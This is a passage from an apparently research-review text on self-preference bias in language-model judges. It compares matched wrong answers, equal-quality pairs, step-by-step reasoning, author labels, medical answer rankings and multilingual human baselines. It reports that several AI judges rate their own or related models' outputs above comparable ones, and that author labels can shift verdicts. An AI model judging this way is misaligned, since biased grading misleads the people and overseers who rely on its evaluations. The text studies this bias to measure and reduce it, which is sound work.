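| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
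| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 |

Each row covers more than 2,000 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The direction was also the same against all four competitors. The two small judges were harder on their own wrong answers than on other models'. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own, and by much less than the original 35.3% suggests.

The re-test includes the two strongest judges in the original study, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, only as competitors. DeepSeek-V3 had shown the clearest tendency to overrate its own answers, so the control did not test the judge whose self-preference was most likely to be real. The researchers also reported no results for reworded answers, although they describe the rewording as part of the set-up they were reproducing.

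Measured against the matched control, the two small judges had no favouritism for the synonym rewording to remove. The rewording made them reject their own wrong answers even more often, so they became more accurate on these questions but not more even-handed.

The small judges may still have some self-preference. Many of the matched answers came from larger models, which may give more convincing reasons even for a wrong option. A small judge might slightly favour its own text but still choose the other model's wrong answer because it is better argued.

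A direct test would replace synonyms in both wrong answers, the judge's own and the matched one, and compare the two changes:

effect specific to the judge's own text = (fall in choices of its own wrong answer) − (fall in choices of the matched wrong answer)

If the edit reduced how often a judge chose its own wrong answers from 35% to 29%, and how often it chose another model's matched wrong answers from 29% to 27%, then 4 of the 6 percentage points would be specific to the judge's own text. This would improve on Mahbub and Feng's comparison with third-party judges, because the same judge has failed the question in both conditions, so its uncertainty would be the same.

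The same design would help explain why judge paraphrasing raised harmful self-preference. An experimenter could give the judge its own paraphrase of the right answer alongside another model's wrong answer. If the judge chose the wrong answer more often than it did before the paraphrasing, the cause couldn't be that the judge had written that answer. It would more likely be that the paraphrase damaged the argument for the right answer, or that the judge and the other model shared a belief.

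### When another model gives the same wrong answer

In the main test, the matched answer only has to be wrong. If the judge chose option B and the other model chose C, the judge may prefer its own answer because it believes B is correct. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a variant that kept only matched answers that chose the same option as the judge. The judge then sees B in both conditions, once with its own reasoning and once with another model's, so its belief about the final answer stays fixed while the author changes.

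They also ran a variant that used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the excess in percentage points for six of the 11 judges, averaged over mathematics, facts and programming, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All matched answers | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
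| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 (1.9) | −5.4 (2.8) | −3.7 (4.2) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.2 (1.4) | −4.8 (2.1) | −6.1 (1.0) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −9.6 (1.6) | −9.1 (2.4) | −4.6 (2.2) |

When both answers made the same mistake, only the first three judges in the table favoured their own. For the other eight, the excess was negative or practically zero, and either agreement with the final answer or guessing could explain most of the apparent self-preference.

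The three strong judges preferred their own version of a mistake by 8 to 13 points over another model's version of the same mistake, so agreement with the final answer doesn't fully explain their preference. This is some of the best evidence that part of self-preference depends on the text itself. But two models can reach the same wrong number by different routes, one by misreading the problem and the other by making an arithmetic error. A judge that misreads the problem again will agree with the first route and may notice the error in the second. The comparison therefore controls only for the judge's agreement with the final answer, and the remaining preference could come from agreement with particular steps, familiar wording or the judge recognizing its own writing.

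This comparison also calls for some caution because Gemma 2 27B's excess with all matched answers is −6.8 points here, while its main results for the same three tasks are all positive. The researchers don't explain the difference.

### Are the matched answers equally good?

A judge has good reason to prefer one wrong answer to another if the first makes a single slip at the end of a sound argument and the second is nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that matching answers by outcome doesn't guarantee equal quality. As a check, they compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of the models that supplied its matched answers. The two were close, with a correlation of 0.85, so on average the matched answers came from models about as able as the judge.

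Even with that average, most of the models that can supply wrong answers for the strongest judge are weaker than it is, so their mistakes may be less convincing than its own. The reverse is true for the weakest judge. These differences in quality would give strong judges a positive excess and weak judges a negative one even if no judge favoured itself, and the results broadly follow this pattern.

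The variant with the two closest models partly tests this explanation. Qwen2.5 32B's excess fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, which is no larger than its standard error. Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9 and remained about two standard errors above zero. So quality probably accounts for part of the apparent self-preference in the strongest judges, though the smaller set of matched answers makes these estimates less precise.

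The news summaries show how much the choice of matched answers can matter. GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points more likely to choose a worse-rated summary when it came from a newer model, such as Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3, than when it came from GPT-4 itself. A simpler explanation than bias against itself is that the newer models wrote better summaries, even though both kinds had lost to the same reference summary. GPT-5.2 judged which summaries were better, which adds another source of error.

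Matched answers from the judge's own family could cause the opposite error. If Qwen2.5 72B also favours text by Qwen2.5 32B, using that text as the control will hide part of the bias. The researchers repeated the analysis without related models, and the results barely changed.

These experiments used few recent judges. Applying the 10% figure to newer models is risky, because GPT-5 was lenient towards its own failed code in the rubric-grading study by Pombal and colleagues.

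### Pairs of equal quality

Researchers can also measure quality first and then pair answers of equal quality, instead of pairing two wrong answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* with 20 models that each answered 100 open-ended requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

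Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones. A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. The researchers subtracted a baseline from pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own:

bias = (share of pairs in which the judge firmly chose its own answer) − (share of other pairs in which it firmly chose an answer designated in advance)

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Those three included DeepSeek-V3-0324, a later version of the judge left out of the matched test on the reading questions.

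Yang and colleagues also checked for guessing. Each judge compared 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, and had to choose the better one at least 80% of the time to pass. Thirteen models passed, of which six favoured themselves, five favoured others and two showed no significant bias. An inability to tell good answers from bad ones therefore can't explain all of the self-preference. Kimi K2 Thinking failed, at 51%, but it is a strong reasoning model, so the requirement to reply with one letter may have caused the failure.

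The baseline doesn't seem able to remove general preferences for a style or a length, although the researchers argue that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair could be the designated one, so if a judge always prefers short answers, the short one will be designated about half the time, and the baseline will be about half of the judge's firm verdicts. A judge that always prefers long answers would have the same baseline. If the first judge also writes short answers, it will choose its own far more often than the baseline, and the method will count its preference for short answers as self-preference. The baseline mainly corrects for how often a judge changes its verdict when the order of the answers changes.

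"Equal quality" is approximate too. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the gap allowed between two answers treated as equal. Averaging the two scores reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Three human experts who grouped 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. These cases were deliberately difficult, so agreement on all pairs may be higher.

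*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical answers, found that all eight of its judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. This result and the finding that many judges undervalue themselves can both be right. The medical study compares each judge with other judges, while the other method compares it with a fixed standard of quality, so a model can have a positive bias on one measure and a negative bias on the other. For example, a judge that chooses its own answer in 20% of equal-quality pairs undervalues itself by the standard of GPT-5 and Gemini. If other judges would choose that answer in only 10% of the same pairs, it still favors the answer more than they do.

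### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

If judges choose their own wrong answers because they can't grade the question, reasoning through it first should help. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference in all five models they tested with it. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B chose its own wrong answer 56.9% of the time without reasoning and 19.3% with it. The improvement was smaller on factual questions, where Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell only from 73.4% to 68.5%. This makes sense, because working through a calculation can reveal a mistake but can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

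They also tested models trained to reason at length, which wrote several hundred to 1,500 tokens before a verdict and did better still in most cases. On programming problems, the long-reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B chose its own wrong program 5.4% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary version without reasoning. But the long-reasoning versions are different models that wrote their own answers and failed different questions, so the gain isn't due to longer reasoning alone.

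A lower rate of harmful self-preference could mean that reasoning made the judge fairer, or only that the judge made fewer mistakes about all models' answers. The matched test can distinguish these explanations. Roytburg and colleagues ran it on the same five models, and the table shows the excess in percentage points without and with step-by-step reasoning.

| Judge | Mathematics | Facts | Programming |
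|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The excess fell in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but in mathematics it rose sharply for the two smaller Qwen models. They became better at rejecting other models' wrong answers but did not improve as much at rejecting their own. This may be because a judge that works through a problem again can repeat its original error, so that its new reasoning matches its own answer step by step.

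The researchers call the evidence for step-by-step reasoning inconsistent and say that self-preference rose on the factual questions. Four of the five judges did choose their own wrong answers more often, but the excess over matched answers fell for all five. The two sets of results also cover very different numbers of cases, so small changes in the table mean little.

Reasoning didn't reliably help on equal-quality pairs either. When Yang and colleagues asked four judges with a strong preference for their own answers to explain their reasoning first, the bias sometimes rose slightly. A more structured prompt had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Splitting the judgment is meant to make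 it less likely that one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, decides the verdict.

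## Removing style altogether, and changing only the author label

When a judge prefers its own version of a mistake to another model's version of the same mistake, the two texts still differ in wording and in the steps of the argument. Chae and colleagues removed the differences in wording by having judges rate sets of ready-made story elements, each of which read the same whichever model had picked it.

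### Sets of story elements from a fixed pool

The pool contained 200 elements, each a one-sentence description of an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 elements as the most useful for writing a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which produced 300 sets.

The sets still contained some information about which model had picked them. A simple classifier took each set, found the five most similar sets among the other 299, and guessed the model that appeared most often among those five. It was right for 152 of the 300 sets, or 50.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. It identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's sets but only 3 of the 30 by Mistral Large 3, whose choices were close to random.

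Every judge then rated all 300 sets, with no author named, from one to seven on four qualities: originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether they made a story worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average ratings than other models' sets. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower, and Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers fitted this equation to the ratings:

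rating = constant + β × (1 if the judge picked the set, otherwise 0) + judge's generosity + quality of the picker's sets + quality of this set

Here β is the number of points a judge adds because the set is its own. With all ten judges, β was 0.181, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.23. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between sets: on every quality, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. Without them, β was 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

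Two judges that rate almost everything alike could produce the whole preference, because such a judge will look biased if other judges rate its sets poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives every set 5.5 and that the other judges rate its sets a point below average. The equation predicts that the judge will also rate its own sets a point lower, and counts the missing deduction as favouritism. The DBG score has the same fault when a judge guesses.

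As a check, the researchers also kept all ten judges and let β differ between them. The average was still 0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so chance could explain the average. The standard deviation across judges was 0.41 points. The experiment therefore found no shared preference, but some judges may have favoured their own sets while others were too hard on theirs.

### Familiarity, recognition and belief without prose

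Chae and colleagues argue that the blind result counts against the familiarity account. Each model had its own pattern of choices, so its own sets should have been the most familiar to it, but it didn't prefer them. This argument extends the account, which is about predictable wording, to patterns of choices. If familiar wording makes judges prefer their own answers, the preference should disappear when every set uses the same sentences, and on average it did. The researchers did not measure how predictable each judge found the sets, so the experiment removed familiar wording without testing its effect.

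The result also fits the self-recognition hypothesis, because the judges probably couldn't tell which sets were their own. Nobody asked them, but each judge saw one set at a time and had no record of its earlier choices, whereas the classifier could compare a set with 299 others labeled with their pickers.

The result is harder to explain by shared belief. A model that picks 20 elements as the most useful should still favor them when it rates them later. For many of the models, however, the choices were not very stable. Two random sets of 20 elements share two on average. Judging by the published similarity scores, two sets by GPT-5.5 typically shared eleven or twelve, but two by Mistral Large 3 shared fewer than three. The models also rated the sets on different qualities from the usefulness they had picked for. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 2.28 points above the others for coherence and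 1.04 points below them for originality, so a model can pick elements as useful and still rate them as conventional.

A judge's belief about a factual answer limits its verdict more than its opinion of a story does. A judge can give a six to any number of story sets, but if it believes that option B is correct, it has to reject option A. A model that chose B once is also likely to choose B again. The story experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt that shared belief matters on reading questions or mathematics problems.

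How firmly a model keeps to a factual answer may also depend on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice, supposedly from a second model, and asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the researchers credited the first answer to another model, showing it made almost no difference (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden). What Gemma had learned about the city was the same in every condition, so that alone can't explain why it held on to an answer presented as its own. However, Gemma was choosing a final answer, which differs somewhat from judging a competitor's.

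### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had picked each set, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had rated almost equally in the blind test. Each pair had one set picked by the judge and one picked by another model. The judge then saw one set at a time, introduced either as "your own selection" or as the selection of "another language model". The table gives the average ratings.

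| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge had picked the set | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model had picked the set | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label added about 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The true source made no difference, largely because the researchers had matched the sets on the judge's own blind ratings, which removed any preference the judge had shown without labels.

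All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label than under the label naming another model, but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with the blind test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated sets 0.44 points higher when they were labelled as its own and did not mark down those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 gave no bonus for its own label and deducted 0.34 points for the other. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the other label removed about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the gap came from marking down sets credited to another model. A third label, such as "a person" or "an unknown source", could have shown whether judges mark down other models in particular or anything that isn't theirs.

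The label also conveyed more than authorship, because the prompt described the elements as the ones the picker had chosen as most useful for a story. A judge told that it was the picker learns that it has already approved of the elements, and may rate them higher to stay consistent. The label effect could therefore be partly a form of shared belief, in which the experimenter supplies the belief.

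To see whether the effect extended to prose, the researchers had the ten models write 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in one style. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised ratings for novelty and excitement, but lowered those for feasibility by 0.116. As a share of the scale, the effect on the overall rating was about a third as large as with story elements. Simple favouritism does not easily explain the drop in feasibility. The judges may have treated proposals labelled as their own as bolder, and so harder to carry out.

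Like the 2024 label swap, these results show that a judge's verdict can change when it takes something to be its own work, but they don't show that a judge can tell who wrote something without being told.

Chae and colleagues left model names out of their labels because names carry reputations. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had used real names on blog posts by ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini chose its own post as the best of the three 45% of the time with no labels, 11% when all the posts were correctly labeled, and 51% when its own posts were labeled as Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under its own name but 18% under Gemini's. Both models seem to have preferred the name "Claude", and a general preference for oneself can't explain Gemini's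 choices, though the study covered only ten blog titles.

### Five models describe the same products, papers and films

Most judges read prose, so it is also useful to vary the style while keeping the facts constant. Laurito and colleagues did this in 2025 with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. A person and five models each described every item, and the same five models then chose between the human description and each model's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-analyses these choices to test whether a judge favours its own descriptions more than its general preferences would predict.

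The method arranges the results in a matrix, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Every cell gives the share of choices in which that judge preferred that writer's text to the human one. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.91** | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.75 | **0.71** | 0.70 |
| Model C | 0.65 | 0.55 | **0.66** |

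Judge A chooses its own text 91% of the time, but this is mostly because every judge likes A's writing and because judge A chooses model-written text more often than the others do. The re-analysis removes both influences:

share = average + writer's appeal + judge's general liking for model text + γ (own text only) + noise

The own-model term, γ, is the extra share a judge gives to its own text. In a complete matrix, it equals the average of the cells in bold minus the average of the rest. In the example, these averages are 0.76 and 0.70, so γ is 0.06. Judge B contributes to γ even though it gives A's text a larger share than its own, because it gives its own text a larger share than we would expect from the other judges' choices.

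In the real data, γ was +0.013 for products, −0.010 for papers and +0.054 for films. The pooled value was +0.019, or about two percentage points. The re-analysis tested whether chance could produce this by matching the five judges to the five writers in all 120 possible ways and recalculating γ each time, as if each judge had written the text matched to it. In 17 of the 120 arrangements, γ was at least 0.019, so p is 0.14.

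Counting each of the 21,828 choices as a separate piece of evidence, a common shortcut, would have given a different answer, because it puts the pooled preference almost four standard errors above zero. But the cells varied far more than random variation in individual choices could explain. When the original researchers repeated one film comparison, with GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's summaries, the result moved from 0.54 to 0.66 to 0.70. This kind of variation averages out with more models, but not with more choices in the same cell.

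Position bias could also have hidden a preference, and it nearly did for one judge. Order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices on pairs with its own product descriptions, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. This lowered its share for its own text from 0.83 to 0.63. Among the pairs where its choice didn't depend on order, it favoured its own text by only 0.019. The re-analysis could check only four combinations of judge and dataset this way, and on average order affected judges' choices no more for their own text than for other text.

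The study had an 80% chance of detecting a pooled preference of 0.034. A large own-model preference is therefore unlikely for these five models, but the study could easily have missed a preference of one or two percentage points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. They all clearly preferred model-written text, and this preference was many times larger than any additional preference for their own text.

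In the re-analysis, the own-model term was much larger, at +0.148, for Tan and colleagues' experiment with retrieved and model-written passages. With four models there are only 24 possible arrangements, and the real one gave the highest γ, so p was 1/24, or 0.042, the lowest value the test allows. However, when related models had a separate term, it was 0.163, compared with 0.203 for the judge's own passages, which also restated what the judge believed.

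### Medical answers ranked without names

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the medical study from 2026, found a strong preference in much newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question.

Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, but this bias varied widely. On average, the other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers between fourth and fifth, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them between first and second, a bias of 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer first almost every time. Its bias of 0.97 places was nearly the largest possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second. Qwen3.8 27B had the smallest bias, 0.32 places. Part of that could be noise, because its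 answers usually came last, and a judge that sometimes ranks at random will move a last-placed answer up by chance.

The bias was no smaller without scoring criteria. When the researchers asked the judges only for an overall ranking on 100 of the questions, the average bias was 1.26 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation.

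Comparing ranks for the same answer removes differences in quality, as long as the other judges assess quality correctly on average, but it doesn't remove differences in taste or opinion. If GPT-5.6 Sol recommends a certain treatment and ranks highly any answer that recommends it, this will count as bias towards its own answers, even if it is the only judge that is right about the treatment. Physicians had not finished checking the answers when the study appeared, so nobody can yet say how much of the preference is harmful.

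This helps explain why the medical study and the product descriptions gave different results. Models that answer a clinical question independently can differ in what they recommend, what they leave out and how much evidence they give. A judge may agree with its own answer on all of these points. Product descriptions based on the same facts give a judge much less to agree with. But the judges were two years apart in age and did different tasks, so shared belief isn't the only possible explanation.

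The researchers then repeated 200 of the questions, labelling every answer with its writer's name. If judges favoured answers they knew to be their own, the labels should have increased the bias. Instead, it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, a drop of 0.094 (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%. Hiding the writers' names therefore does little to prevent this kind of preference.

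### Effect sizes in seven languages

Human verdicts are available in a multilingual benchmark from November 2026. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Twelve judges compared the same pairs in both orders. For each judge and each related writer, the researchers calculated

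excess = (judge's preference for the writer − people's preference for it) − (the same difference for six control judges)

If people prefer the writer's answers 50% of the time, the judge 62% and the control judges 52%, the judge's excess preference is 10 percentage points. The control judges come from other model families, so subtracting their figure removes the effect of preferences that most models share.

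Nine of the twelve combinations had an excess between 5.2 and 11.0 points. Averaged over all twelve, the excess was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) and smallest for safety (1.7). Only two combinations paired a judge with its own exact model. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, but Llama 3.3 70B undervalued its own by 3.2.

Judges' preference for longer answers probably explains some of these differences. The benchmark researchers measured how much more often each judge chose the longer answer than people did, and reported the average length of each model's answers. The table lists these figures alongside the excess for eight of the combinations. The last column averages the published figures over the languages in which each writer's answers appeared.

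| Judge | Writer | Excess (points) | Length of the writer's answers, compared with the other four writers | Judge's extra liking for longer answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 | Longest | +10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | Shortest | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 | Longest | +5.1 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | Shortest | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 | Middling | +9.8 |
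| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 | Longest | +10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | Shortest, or close to it | +6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | Second shortest | +9.4 |

GPT-4o-mini favoured long answers much more than people did. It overrated its own answers, which were the longest in all six languages where they appeared, and underrated GPT-4's, which were the shortest in English. GPT-5 favoured long answers in English less than people did, and it overrated GPT-4's short ones. A preference for a certain length could produce all four GPT results without any preference for a related model's text. It can't explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which generally preferred long answers but favoured the short answers of two related models.

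The judges in this benchmark are somewhat older than those in the medical study, and only one person annotated each pair before another reviewed the result. Given these limitations, 5 to 11 points is a reasonable estimate of how far such judges differ from both people and unrelated models. This is close to the 3.4 to 8.4 points that Awuni and colleagues found between model families.

### Why a label can matter in one setting and hardly in another

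One author label added 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, which is hard to reconcile with another that slightly reduced the bias in medical rankings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that telling a judge it had written an item hardly changed its ratings, but placing the same item in the judge's own earlier turn of the conversation raised them.

The label's effect may depend partly on how much evidence the material gives a judge. A list of 20 story elements offers few grounds for choosing between a four and a five, so a hint about the source can determine the score. A full medical answer contains claims that a judge can check against its own knowledge, and in the medical study the judge also had seven other answers for comparison. The effect of the 2024 label swap on GPT-4's verdicts also varied, from large for one collection of news summaries to small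 for the other.

The labels also gave the judges different information. With "Your own selection", a judge knew the selection was its own, but it could recognise itself in "GPT-5.6 Sol" only if it knew its own name, and models often don't. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji gave GPT-4o lists of good and bad words and asked it to match each word with one of two model names. Through OpenAI's API, with no information about its identity, GPT-4o showed no preference for "GPT". When the researchers added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, it favoured "GPT" more than 90% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, it favoured that name almost every time.

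The assigned identity also affected ratings, though much less. When GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When Lehr and colleagues told it that it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12. The effect depends on the identity the model is given, true or not. In the medical study, the instructions told each judge that it was an expert US physician, so it may have read "GPT-5.6 Sol" as the name of another system. Asking each judge which model it was would have tested this.

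Names also carry reputations, as the blog posts showed, and every answer in the medical study had a name. The measured bias is the difference between a judge's ranking of its own answers and the other judges' ranking of them, so it can fall when only the second changes. If the other seven judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers slightly higher when they saw its name, Claude's bias would shrink even if it ranked itself as before. Claude Opus 5 was the only judge whose drop in bias remained statistically significant after correction for testing eight judges, and it already ranked itself almost as high as possible.

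A small influence can also change ratings without changing rankings. If a label adds 0.4 points to one answer, its rating always changes, but it moves up a place only if the next answer was less than 0.4 points ahead. An experiment could separate these possibilities by collecting both ratings and rankings for the same medical answers with four kinds of label (none, the model's name, "your own answer" and "another model's answer"). If "your own answer" raised the ratings and the model's name did not, the most likely reason for the small effect in the medical study would be that the judges did not know their own names.
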